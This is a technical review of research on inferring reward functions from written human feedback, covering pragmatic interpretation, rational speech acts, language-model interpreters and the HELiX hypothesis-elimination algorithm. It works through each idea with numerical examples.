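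The models can judge which preferences are suitable, but they still apply unsuitable ones when they write. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when that was its only task. When it had to write the message, a judging model scored the presence of those same preferences at 9.4 out of 10. Merely adding an instruction to write an answer shifted the models' decisions towards applying a preference. A system might therefore do better to decide where a comment applies in a separate step, before it writes.

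Politeness and sarcasm both make a comment's wording differ from the rater's judgment. A courteous rater may write "it might be nice to know why she quit" about a serious fault, and the learner will underestimate the fault. Sarcasm, which *Sarc7* (2025) defines as conveying the opposite of the literal meaning, can turn a complaint into praise. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a detector that checks for a mismatch between a remark's literal sentiment and the sentiment expected under social norms. It classified "A truly charming publication" as sincere because the words were positive and praise is socially normal. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) offers a benchmark for the related problem of mock politeness, drawn partly from a television screenplay.

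A rater can also notice a real problem but mistake its cause. Suppose a summary makes the same point three times and the rater calls it "too long". A system that takes this literally may cut part of the plot and keep the repetition. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes in choosing the better option, but a model of comments must also allow for explanations that don't match the real reason for the verdict.

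Some comments make no sense without the rest of the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which depends on the numbered steps before it. The comment also mixes praise with a complaint that the answer stopped early. Only 5 of the 443 user turns the researchers labelled fell into more than one category, so mixed comments may be rarer from ordinary chat users than from raters whose job is to evaluate.

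### What silence means

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, worked out how a learner can interpret silence when trainers give reward and punishment. Let μ₊ be the probability that the trainer stays silent after an action they consider right, μ₋ the probability after one they consider wrong, and ε the probability that they misjudge the action. Then

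P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

Suppose a trainer usually rewards good actions and ignores bad ones, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then follows 18% of good actions and 82% of bad ones. If good and bad actions were equally likely beforehand, silence lowers the probability that the action was good from 50% to 18%. For a trainer who usually punishes bad actions and ignores good ones, silence raises that probability to 82% by the same calculation.

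Loftin and colleagues found that trainers mainly gave rewards in 125 sessions and mainly gave punishments in only 6. Trainers gave both in 93 sessions and hardly any feedback in 3. Silence therefore suggested a mistake in most of the sessions where it was informative.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, got the opposite result. They asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in Pac-Man videos, and the volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time. The program learned better when it counted silence as approval, even if the researchers had told the volunteers that it would count as disapproval. This is partly because the moves in the videos were better than random, so approving every move also worked better than disapproving of every move.

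A designer therefore shouldn't assume that silence means the same thing for every rater. A rater who lists every fault but doesn't mention the stiff prose probably has no objection to it, while one who mentions only the worst faults may still dislike it. The rater's other comments can help show which habit they have.

### From sentiment to rewards

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a feedback model for comments that people write freely. They describe behaviour by its features, such as the colour and shape of the objects a robot collects, and give each feature an unknown reward weight. The learner first measures the sentiment of a comment, then works out which features the comment is about. It distinguishes three kinds of comment:

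- *Evaluative* feedback, such as "Good job", judges what the learner did. Its target is every feature of that behaviour.
- *Imperative* feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room", names something the learner should have done. Its target is the features of that alternative.
- *Descriptive* feedback, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", is about a feature directly.

In these terms, "stop using bullet points" is descriptive even though it is phrased as a command, because it identifies a bad feature rather than a particular better summary.

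The learner then treats sentiment as a noisy measurement of reward:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

Here w₁ is the weight of the first feature and f₁ is the share of the comment that concerns it. The shares add up to 1. The noise has a variance of 0.5. Each weight starts with an average of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts it between −10 and 10 with a probability of about 95%. After the first comment, each estimated weight moves to

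wₖ = 25 fₖ × sentiment / (25 Σ fⱼ² + 0.5)

The learner gave the comment "The light-blue squares are high valued" a sentiment of +13. Only one feature is involved, so f = 1 and its weight rises to 25 × 13 / 25.5, or 12.7. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 5 to 0.7.

Suppose the teacher instead praises a trajectory, also with a sentiment of +13, in which the robot collected one blue square and one pink circle. Each feature has a share of 0.5, and both weights rise to 12.5 × 13 / 13, or 12.5. The learner now has a good estimate of their average but is as uncertain about the difference between them as it was before the comment. If the teacher then criticises pink circles with a sentiment of −10, their weight falls to −9.2 and the weight of blue squares rises to 32.6, because the learner infers that the blue square earned the praise.

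Nothing in the game was worth more than 10 points, so these weights measure the teacher's enthusiasm and aren't accurate estimates of points. The robot only needs to rank the objects, but an effusive teacher and a reserved one with the same preferences would produce different weights.

For summaries, the calculation shows that "Accurate" is more useful than "Good summary", because general praise for summary A would raise the weights of both accuracy and bullet points.

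### Testing the model with people

Sumers and colleagues studied how people teach by having 104 pairs play a game. On each of ten levels, one player steered a robot for eight seconds, collecting coloured shapes whose values only the other player, the teacher, could see. The teacher then sent comments. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, and some rounds contained more than one kind. These percentages are approximate because a classifier sorted the feedback. Teachers tended to describe the valuable objects early on and switch to simple praise as the learner improved.

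The researchers then replaced the human learner with one of three programs and recruited another 148 people to teach them. The *literal* program used the equations above, with a word-based tool to measure sentiment and a word list to identify colours, shapes and corners. The *pragmatic* program added two assumptions about what people leave unsaid. It treated a neutral remark such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each comment it lowered the weight of every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned. The third program was a small neural network trained on the earlier human games to predict rewards.

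| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the highest possible |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program nearly matched the human learners, even though the humans also saw their score after each round. But the comparison favors the program in one respect, because some human learners ignored the comments and some teachers misunderstood the task.

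The pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptive comments. In a separate test that used only descriptive comments, the pragmatic program scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. The neural network couldn't handle negative descriptive comments ("Stop using bullet points" is an example) because it had rarely seen any in training.

The rule about unmentioned features suits a game with nine kinds of object, where a teacher can name the few that matter. It would be dangerous to apply to summaries, because a rater who mentions three qualities leaves dozens unmentioned and may want many of them. A better rule would need to explain why a speaker mentions some things and not others.

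The tone of a remark can be misleading too. The programs split comments at punctuation, so the rater's comment would become three remarks. One of these, "But it leaves out why she quit", contains no strongly emotional word, so the sentiment tool might well score it as neutral. The pragmatic program would then count it as praise. This is harmless if the program links the remark to the missing reason, because the summary should include that reason. If the program applies the remark to the whole summary, the complaint raises the weight of everything the summary contains.

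### Using a language model as the interpreter

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed translating what people say into the rigid format needed to train reward models. Language models can now do this without a word list for each task. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tested the approach on 772 pieces of feedback from 26 people.

A simulated robot took ten steps across a grid with pictures of furniture on it. The participants, but not the robot, could see the path it was supposed to follow. After each attempt, a participant typed a comment such as "Go above the clock". GPT-4o received the comment, the robot's route and the positions of the furniture, and returned a list of squares labelled 1 for good or 0 for bad. The robot kept a separate estimate for each square, which started at 0.5 and rose to 0.75 after a single label of 1.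 The robot then planned the best route and tried again, for four rounds.

The comments worked well only after the researchers told people how to write them. Without instructions, participants mentioned things that weren't available to GPT-4o, such as the path itself, or told the robot to go back to its first attempt. These comments gave no better results than comparisons of two routes (p = 0.55). The instructions asked people to judge each route by itself, describe places by step number or nearby furniture, and say which places were good or bad. Comments were about 17 words long with or without the instructions.

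| Feedback over four rounds | Attempts that ended with a perfect route |
|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Comparisons of two routes | 0% |
| Overall sentiment of a comment | 0% |
| Correct labels for every square visited | 25.0% |

With instructions, comments did about as well as correct labels, partly because a comment can point to a good square that the robot hasn't visited. The labels derived from comments were right only 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for labels derived from comparisons, which credit or blame every square that differs between the two routes. The study counted rounds of feedback, and typing 17 words takes longer than clicking, so the advantage of comments per minute of a rater's time is probably smaller.

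Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also ran tests with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube. Ten comments were enough to produce an orange X on one face of the cube, while ten comparisons made no real difference. But one of the researchers wrote the comments, and nearly all of them stated the goal outright. The test shows that a language model can pass on a goal someone can already describe, but it gives little evidence about goals that people recognise only when they see them.

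Converting comments into labels in this way rests on several assumptions. The rater and the interpreter must use the same names for the parts of the behaviour, which is why the furniture helped. The comment must be about the current attempt, so the instructions forbade references to earlier ones. All labels carry equal weight, so "wrong" and "horrible" both become 0. The learner also treats the labels as independent, although one misreading of "above the clock" can mislabel several squares at once. Finally, a square that nobody mentions gets no label, so the learner infers nothing from the omission.

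A label of 1 or 0 suits this task because every square is either on the path or off it. A line in a summary can be accurate but badly formatted, so it would need a separate label for each quality. No line states the missing reason, so the interpreter would have to write one and mark it as good. The instruction about bullet points would need labels for summaries that don't exist yet.

Even with instructions, people described the same route very differently. The sets of labels from two participants overlapped by only 22% on average, up from 10% without instructions. The researchers also gave the same comments to five language models and found that disagreement between the models was a useful sign that a label may be wrong. Labels were correct 84% of the time when all five models produced them, but only 43% of the time when just one did. A designer could keep only the labels that most models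 agree on, or ask the rater what the comment meant when the models disagree.

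## Modelling the rater as choosing what to say

When a participant typed "Go above the clock", GPT-4o turned the comment into labels for squares on a grid. The method didn't account for what else the participant could have typed. But the words people choose not to use can be informative too. A rater who calls a summary "accurate" could just as easily have called it "excellent", so they probably saw a fault in it.

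Jeon and colleagues capture this by applying their scheme to sentences. The choice set Λ contains the sentences the rater might have used, and the grounding treats all the behaviours consistent with a sentence λ as equally likely. If G(λ) is the set of those behaviours, the probability of the sentence is

P(λ | r) = exp(β × average of r over G(λ)) / Σ exp(β × average of r over G(λ′))

where the sum runs over every sentence λ′ in Λ.

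### "Do not go into the water"

A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. On a *literal* interpretation, standing still is as good as any other behaviour that keeps it out of the water. A *pragmatic* interpretation also takes into account what else the rater could have said. Jeon and colleagues argue that standing still is the wrong response because a rater who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

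For example, suppose the robot can stay still, go round the water to a goal, or go through the water to the goal. Under reward 1, these are worth 0, 1 and −1, so the rater wants the robot to reach the goal dry. Under reward 2, they are worth 1, 0 and 0, so the rater wants it to stay still. The two reward functions are equally likely at first, and β = 5. The rater can choose from three sentences.

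| Sentence | Behaviours it allows | Average under reward 1 | Average under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | Stay still, go round | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Stay still" | Stay still | 0 | 1 |
| "Go to the goal" | Go round, go through | 0 | 0 |

The weights are exp(5 × 0.5) = 12.2 for an average of 0.5, exp(5) = 148.4 for an average of 1, and 1 for an average of 0. The probability of the first sentence is therefore

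- under reward 1: 12.2 / (12.2 + 1 + 1) = 0.86
- under reward 2: 12.2 / (12.2 + 148.4 + 1) = 0.075

After hearing it, the robot gives reward 1 a probability of 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.075), or 0.92, and goes round the water.

If we add "Go round the water" to the set, its average is 1 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2. The first sentence now has a probability of 12.2 / 162.6 = 0.075 under both reward functions, so hearing it leaves the probability of reward 1 at 0.50. The robot still avoids the water, but it has no reason to prefer going round to staying still.

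The rater said "Do not go into the water" in both cases. That sentence has the same average reward under either reward function, so the robot learns only from the sentences the rater passed over. With three sentences to choose from, only a rater who wants the robot to stay still has a much better option. Adding the fourth also gives a much better option to a rater who wants the robot to go round the water.

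The Boltzmann rule handles near-copies badly, which makes this worse. If the set also contains a paraphrase, such as "Walk round the water", the probability of reward 1 falls to 0.34, and the robot should stay still. A designer can reduce such effects by weighting each sentence by how readily it comes to mind, but then has to justify the weights. If "Go round the water" has a tenth of the weight of the other sentences and there is no paraphrase, the probability of reward 1 is 0.85.

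### Rational speech acts

Cognitive scientists already had a standard model for this kind of reasoning, the *rational speech acts* framework. It has three parts:

1. A literal listener knows only what the words mean, and rules out whatever would make the sentence false.
2. A speaker chooses a sentence by the Boltzmann rule, according to its effect on the literal listener.
3. A pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the sentence to what the speaker had in mind.

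Suppose a rater writes "Some of the facts are right", and could have written "All of the facts are right". The first sentence is literally true even if every fact is right, so a literal listener who reads it gives probability one half to all the facts being right and one half to only some being right. In the usual version of the framework, the rater wants the listener to believe the truth. With β = 1, the rater uses each sentence in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give the truth after reading it. If all the facts are right, the rater writes "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If only some are right, "all" would be false, so the rater always writes "some". A pragmatic listener who reads "some" therefore gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%, to at least one fact being wrong.

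Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment of language is equivalent to this framework. The grounding serves as the literal listener, the rater is the speaker, and the learner is the pragmatic listener. However, the rater in the water example wants the listener to behave well, while the rater in the facts example wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. The framework allows either aim, but a learner that assumes the wrong one can misread what people say.

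### Instructions and descriptions

A mushroom expert can tell a beginner "Take the spotted red one", which is an *instruction*, or "Green ones are good", which is a *description* of the reward function. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied when each is more useful. This depends on the speaker's *horizon* H, the number of decisions the speaker expects the listener to make after hearing them. The horizon is one way to formalise the doubt about whether a rater who writes "stop using bullet points" means only this summary or all later ones too.

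In their game, a guide advises a tourist who picks one mushroom from each patch of three. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid mushrooms get nothing for their colour or pattern. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The value of a sentence to the guide is

value = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unseen patch

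Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). "Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 point here but only 0.25 on average in later patches, because two thirds of them don't contain that mushroom and a literal tourist then picks at random. "Green is +2" doesn't help in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist picks at random and earns −0.67 on average. In later patches it earns about 1.29. The instruction is better if the tourist visits only this patch, but the description is better if the tourist visits this patch and three more, averaging 0.80 per patch against 0.44.

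To see whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise 28 tourists each, which produced 2,772 utterances. Participants chose from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit no more patches, and descriptions when the tourist would visit one or three more.

The researchers then gave these utterances to several simulated listeners and calculated how well each would do in a new patch. A tourist who knew the value of every feature would average 1.75.

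| How the listener interprets the utterance | Average reward in a new patch |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatically, inferring H from the utterance | 0.94 |

The last listener treats an instruction as a sign of a short horizon and a description as a sign of a long one. It did slightly better than the listener given the true horizon, probably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. The researchers tuned the speaker model's β on these same utterances, which may have favoured the pragmatic listeners. But the last listener scored at least 0.85 at every β they tried, from 1 to 10.

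In simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind generalised too far and did worse than a literal listener. In the experiment with people, however, always assuming H = 4 worked better on average than literal interpretation.

All of the gain from pragmatic interpretation came from instructions. Interpreting pragmatically with an inferred horizon raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions.

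A listener can infer more from an instruction than its literal meaning. A literal listener who hears "Take the spotted red mushroom" learns nothing about what to take from a patch that doesn't contain one. A pragmatic listener considers which reward functions would make that good advice and infers that spots are probably valuable.

The pragmatic listener misinterpreted descriptions because its speaker model assumes that speakers care only about what the tourist picks. Such a speaker would exaggerate, because the false "Spotted is +2" can steer a tourist towards spotted mushrooms more reliably than the true "Spotted is +1". Given "Spotted is +1", the listener therefore assigns substantial probability to other values, including +2. Participants almost always chose the true description, so the listener would have done better to take descriptions literally. Sumers and colleagues suggest modelling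 speakers as valuing truth as well as results.

The experiment also shows a drawback of following instructions literally. In 57% of the instructions, participants named a mushroom that was best in the visible patch but not overall. The researchers let a literal learner keep following such an instruction while it also learned from experience. A learner told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after it had learned that spotted green ones were probably better.

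### The preference behind a request

The mushroom guides had to choose between an instruction and a description, but ordinary requests often combine the two. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight and also suggests that the airline matters to them, since they could have identified the flight by its price. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model such a sentence u as a mixture:

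P(u | r) = α × P_action(u | r) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | r)

The first term is the probability of saying u to get the best flight on offer, and the second is the probability of saying u to describe one's tastes. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5.

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, and the customer likes either JetBlue or expensive flights. Both kinds of customer want this flight, so the first term is the same for both, say 0.5. When describing their tastes, customers who like JetBlue say "JetBlue" with probability 0.8, and the others say it with probability 0.2. The mixture is then 0.65 for customers who like JetBlue and 0.35 for the others, so the learner assigns a 65% probability to the customer liking JetBlue. That probability would be 50% from the action alone and 80% from the description alone.

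To test the model, the researchers paired online workers for a booking game. One player knew a randomly generated set of preferences about eight features of a flight, and the other had to book flights that matched those preferences. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. The learner read the messages from a game and then chose one of three flights in each of 1,000 new sets. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

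| Learner | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Action only | 52.8% |
| Description only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| The better of the first two in each round, chosen in hindsight | 62.9% |

The combined learner did almost as well as one that knew three of the eight preferences exactly (60.2%). It beat the description-only learner by a small but statistically significant margin. The description term mattered most after one or two messages. The action term became more useful later, because players kept mentioning the same strong preferences, whereas each flight they wanted gave evidence about all eight features.

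The hindsight result shows that a learner could gain more by recognising which kind of message it is reading. This is difficult even for people. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" could express a general liking for JetBlue or just identify one flight among three.

The test used the 91 games in which players had communicated best, so accuracy with ordinary customers would probably be lower. To calculate the speaker's probabilities, Lin and colleagues used a fixed list of short messages from the training data as the choice set. This is practical but may leave out messages that a particular customer was considering.

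### When the rater isn't trying to teach

Pragmatic interpretation assumes that people choose their words carefully. Suppose instead that the rater by the water says the first thing that comes to mind, as long as it fits what they want. If they want the robot to go round, they pick at random between "Do not go into the water" and "Go to the goal". If they want it to stay still, they pick at random between "Do not go into the water" and "Stay still". The probability of hearing "Do not go into the water" is one half in both cases, so the robot's estimate should remain at 0.50, and its estimate of 0.92 is overconfident.

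A learner may not know whether a person is choosing their words or actions to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined which assumption is safer, using demonstrations instead of sentences. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a *literal* person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a *pedagogic* person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

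Suppose the grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%, to the grass being forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is a teacher is certain of it. The first robot is right but too unsure if the person was a teacher, and the second can be certain of something false if the person was literal.

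Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff U:

U(teacher, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pragmatic robot)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would. So a robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for a literal person, and it can do much worse.

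They then tested the robots on routes that 60 people had drawn across a grid, where stepping on some colours of tile lost them points. Some participants played only for their own points, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot inferred the rewards significantly less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from teachers. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both learned from teachers, although that difference wasn't significant.

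Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the participants in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers hadn't identified.

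A model that predicted people's routes better didn't help the robot either. If only one kind of rater makes a certain remark, a single instance of it identifies the rater's kind. A model that also gets the remark's frequency right will predict better but infer nothing more about the rater. It may even infer less if it is worse at explaining the remarks that both kinds make.

Someone who types a comment to a system is usually communicating, while a person walking to a goal may not be, so pragmatic interpretation is more reasonable for comments than for demonstrations. The mushroom experiment supports this. However, the loss on descriptions has the same kind of cause as the pragmatic robot's failure, because the participants were trying to help but not in the way the model assumed.

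### What language models make easier

Sumers and colleagues assumed that the listener knew what each sentence referred to. Lin and colleagues trained a network to work this out, and it chose the right flight for 74% of the messages. Language models from 2025 handle short, concrete instructions much better. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to build structures from coloured blocks. With complete instructions, all three averaged over 95% accuracy. When a speaker left out the colour or the number of blocks, the models usually filled the gap as people do, by repeating what they had just built (89% to 98% of the time without any examples).

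The models adjusted less well to the speaker. One speaker, Pia, left out details only when the builder could recover them from context. For another, Lisa, the usual guess was wrong in 8 of 12 incomplete instructions. The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 25%, so a builder should learn to question Lisa and trust Pia. Gemini asked each of them about 12 questions in 20 instructions, Claude asked about 9, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. Yet in a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had reported clearly lower confidence in their answers to Lisa's incomplete instructions.

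Language models can also propose the sentences a rater might have used. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) notes that earlier work relied on small, fixed sets of alternatives, partly because listing them was impractical. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which extends rational speech acts to figurative language, has a language model write 50 alternatives for each situation and weights them by the model's probabilities. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026) generates three alternatives at a time without showing the model the original sentence, and asks people to rate them against human-written sentences. *PragReST* (2026) trains the language model itself to compare what a speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else.

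Even with a longer list, the designer doesn't know which sentences this rater had in mind. A language model would very likely generate "Go round the water", which takes the robot from 0.92 to 0.50, and perhaps a paraphrase, which takes it to 0.34. Weighting the sentences by the model's probabilities replaces the designer's guess with an estimate of what people usually write, but a given rater may write differently.

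The learner must also combine evidence from many comments. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a version of the flight task in which the models saw customers' choices instead of messages. After five rounds, the best of eight untrained models chose correctly 58% of the time, compared with 81% for exact Bayesian updating. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a small model, to copy the guesses made by exact Bayesian updating, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 76%. Training on the customers' true choices raised accuracy only to 61%.

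In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of the trained models. The estimates were more accurate in the model trained to copy the Bayesian guesses. So a language model can learn to accumulate evidence about a person. But this training needs an exact Bayesian method to copy, and someone has to build that method on a feedback model. For written comments, they would have to decide which sentences the rater considered, whether the rater was trying to teach, and how far ahead the rater was thinking.

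A designer can test how much the choice of alternative sentences matters by generating several sets of them and repeating the inference with each. In the example of the robot by the water, the probability of a reward function ranges from 0.34 to 0.92 depending on the set, so the learner should ask the rater, "Do you want me to go to the other side?"

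## Proving that an agent can learn from text alone

A learner that interprets each comment well may still never do what the rater wants, because the comments may never prompt it to try something better. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study when a learner that reads comments but never sees a reward is certain to improve. (A different group wrote *RLHF and IIA*.) Their first example is close to the comment about the woman who left her job: "the summary is mostly accurate, but it overlooks the main character's motivation."

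The theory builds on a benchmark, *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), which gives an agent a written instruction, lets it act and then gives it written feedback. The benchmark also calculates a reward, but only to evaluate the agent. Its eight sets of tasks include recommending films, writing poems with a fixed number of syllables and moving a robot arm. Feedback can report how well the agent did, explain what was good or bad about a past action, or suggest an action to take or avoid. Software writes all the feedback from templates, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents cope with comments from real people.

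Cheng and colleagues argued informally that learning from text is no harder than learning from reward if the instruction is clear enough for a language model to recognise success, because the model could then supply the reward itself. Xu and colleagues define the problem precisely enough to prove results of this kind.

### Hypotheses and the verifier

On each attempt, the agent picks an action a, reads a comment o and earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* η is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and comments each action would receive. A hypothesis might begin "The reader wants the main character's reasons, in prose". One hypothesis, η*, is true.

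The agent knows the *reward mapping*, which turns a hypothesis into a reward r_η(a) for each action, but it doesn't need to know how a hypothesis produces comments. In the models of Jeon and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, by contrast, the designer has to state the probability of each sentence.

Instead of those probabilities, the agent has a *verifier*, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that gives a penalty of 0 if the comment fits the hypothesis and up to 1 if it doesn't. A penalty of 0 means only that this comment doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which could still be false.

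Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent guesses heads or tails, then reads "match" or "miss". Their verifier gives a penalty of 1 to any hypothesis that makes the result impossible. If the agent guesses heads and reads "match", the hypothesis that the probability is 0 gets a penalty of 1, and the other two get 0. A longer comment, such as one adding that the coin seems to favour tails, could also count against 0.5 if the verifier were able to use it.

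Since comments and verifiers both contain errors, the theory doesn't require the true hypothesis to avoid penalties altogether. It requires *unbiased feedback*, which means that for every action, no other hypothesis has a lower average penalty than the true one:

average of ℓ(a, o, η*) ≤ average of ℓ(a, o, η), for every η

Suppose the coin's verifier instead penalizes a hypothesis by the squared difference between the result (1 for a match, 0 for a miss) and the hypothesis's probability of a match. If the true probability of heads is 0.5 and the agent guesses heads, the average penalty is 0.25 for the hypothesis of 0.5, 0.41 for 0.1 and 0.50 for 0. The true hypothesis still gets penalties, but its average is the lowest.

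### How much a comment reveals

The number of attempts an agent needs depends on how much the comments reveal about rewards. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*, which extends a measure that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. It is roughly the largest number of times that an agent could still mispredict an action's reward after using every earlier comment.

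To define it, take a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ and a new action a. The new action is *ε-independent* of the list if there are two hypotheses, η and η′, for which

Σ [average of ℓ(aᵢ, o, η) − lowest possible average] ≤ ε², and |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε

The averages are over the comments that η′ would produce. The first condition means η fits those comments almost as well as any hypothesis could. The second means the two hypotheses still disagree about the reward of the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action is independent of the ones before it, for some fixed threshold of at least ε.

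Suppose an agent has to find a five-step solution to a mathematics problem, with 10 possible steps at each position. Only the completely correct solution earns a reward. The table ignores constants.

| Feedback | Formula | Dimension | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 10⁵ | 100,000 | The agent may have to try every solution |
| Position of the first error | 10 × 5 | 50 | The agent can find one step at a time |
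| Correction of the first error | 5 | 5 | Each comment supplies a correct step |
| The full answer | 1 | 1 | One comment is enough |

The drop from 100,000 attempts to 50 doesn't depend on language, since the position of an error is just a number. A score that counted the correct steps would also let the agent change one step at a time and find the answer within 46 attempts. The example therefore shows that detailed feedback is more useful than a single right-or-wrong signal, and comments are one convenient way to give it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) likewise found in experiments that training with written critiques generally worked better than training with only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback.

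### When text is no harder than reward

Comments can also reveal less than a reward would. If a rater cares about accuracy but comments only on style, no amount of reading will teach the agent to be accurate. Xu and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call *discriminative feedback*. For some constant C, every action and every pair of hypotheses must satisfy

[r_η(a) − r_η′(a)]² ≤ C × [average of ℓ(a, o, η′) − lowest possible average]

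Here the comments come from η. A false hypothesis that gets the reward badly wrong must therefore receive a noticeably higher penalty. If this condition holds and the penalties are multiplied by C, the transfer eluder dimension is never larger than Russo and Van Roy's dimension for learning directly from rewards.

The two coin verifiers show that the condition depends on the verifier as well as the comments. If the agent guesses heads, the hypotheses of 0.5 and 0.1 predict average rewards that differ by 0.4. The squared verifier gives the false hypothesis an extra penalty of 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which equals 0.4², so the condition holds for this pair with C = 1. Under either hypothesis, both a match and a miss are possible, so the original verifier never separates the two and the condition fails, even though the agent reads the same words.

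*Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the same argument to critiques that train a language model's weights.

### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, works by eliminating hypotheses:

1. Start with every hypothesis and take a random action.
2. Read the comment and update each hypothesis's average penalty. Discard hypotheses whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a set margin, which shrinks over time.
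3. Look for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis. If there is one, take it.
4. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts for any action, and take that action.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose one hypothesis gives bullet points a reward of 1 and prose 0.2, while another gives bullet points 0.1 and prose 0.9. The hypotheses disagree about which format is best, so HELiX tries bullet points, which have the highest predicted reward. The reader may be delighted. If the reader instead comments "stop using bullet points", that counts against the first hypothesis. Once HELiX has discarded that hypothesis, it writes prose.

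Step 3 prevents pointless exploration. In the coin example, tails is at least as good as heads under all three hypotheses, so after its first random guess HELiX always chooses tails, without finding out which hypothesis is true.

The guarantee limits *cumulative regret*, the total reward the agent loses over T attempts compared with always taking the best action. Apart from constants and logarithms of T, the limit is

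T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can meaningfully tell apart. The square root softens the differences in the mathematics example. Replacing "wrong" with the position of the first error cuts the dimension by a factor of 2,000 but this limit by a factor of only about 45.

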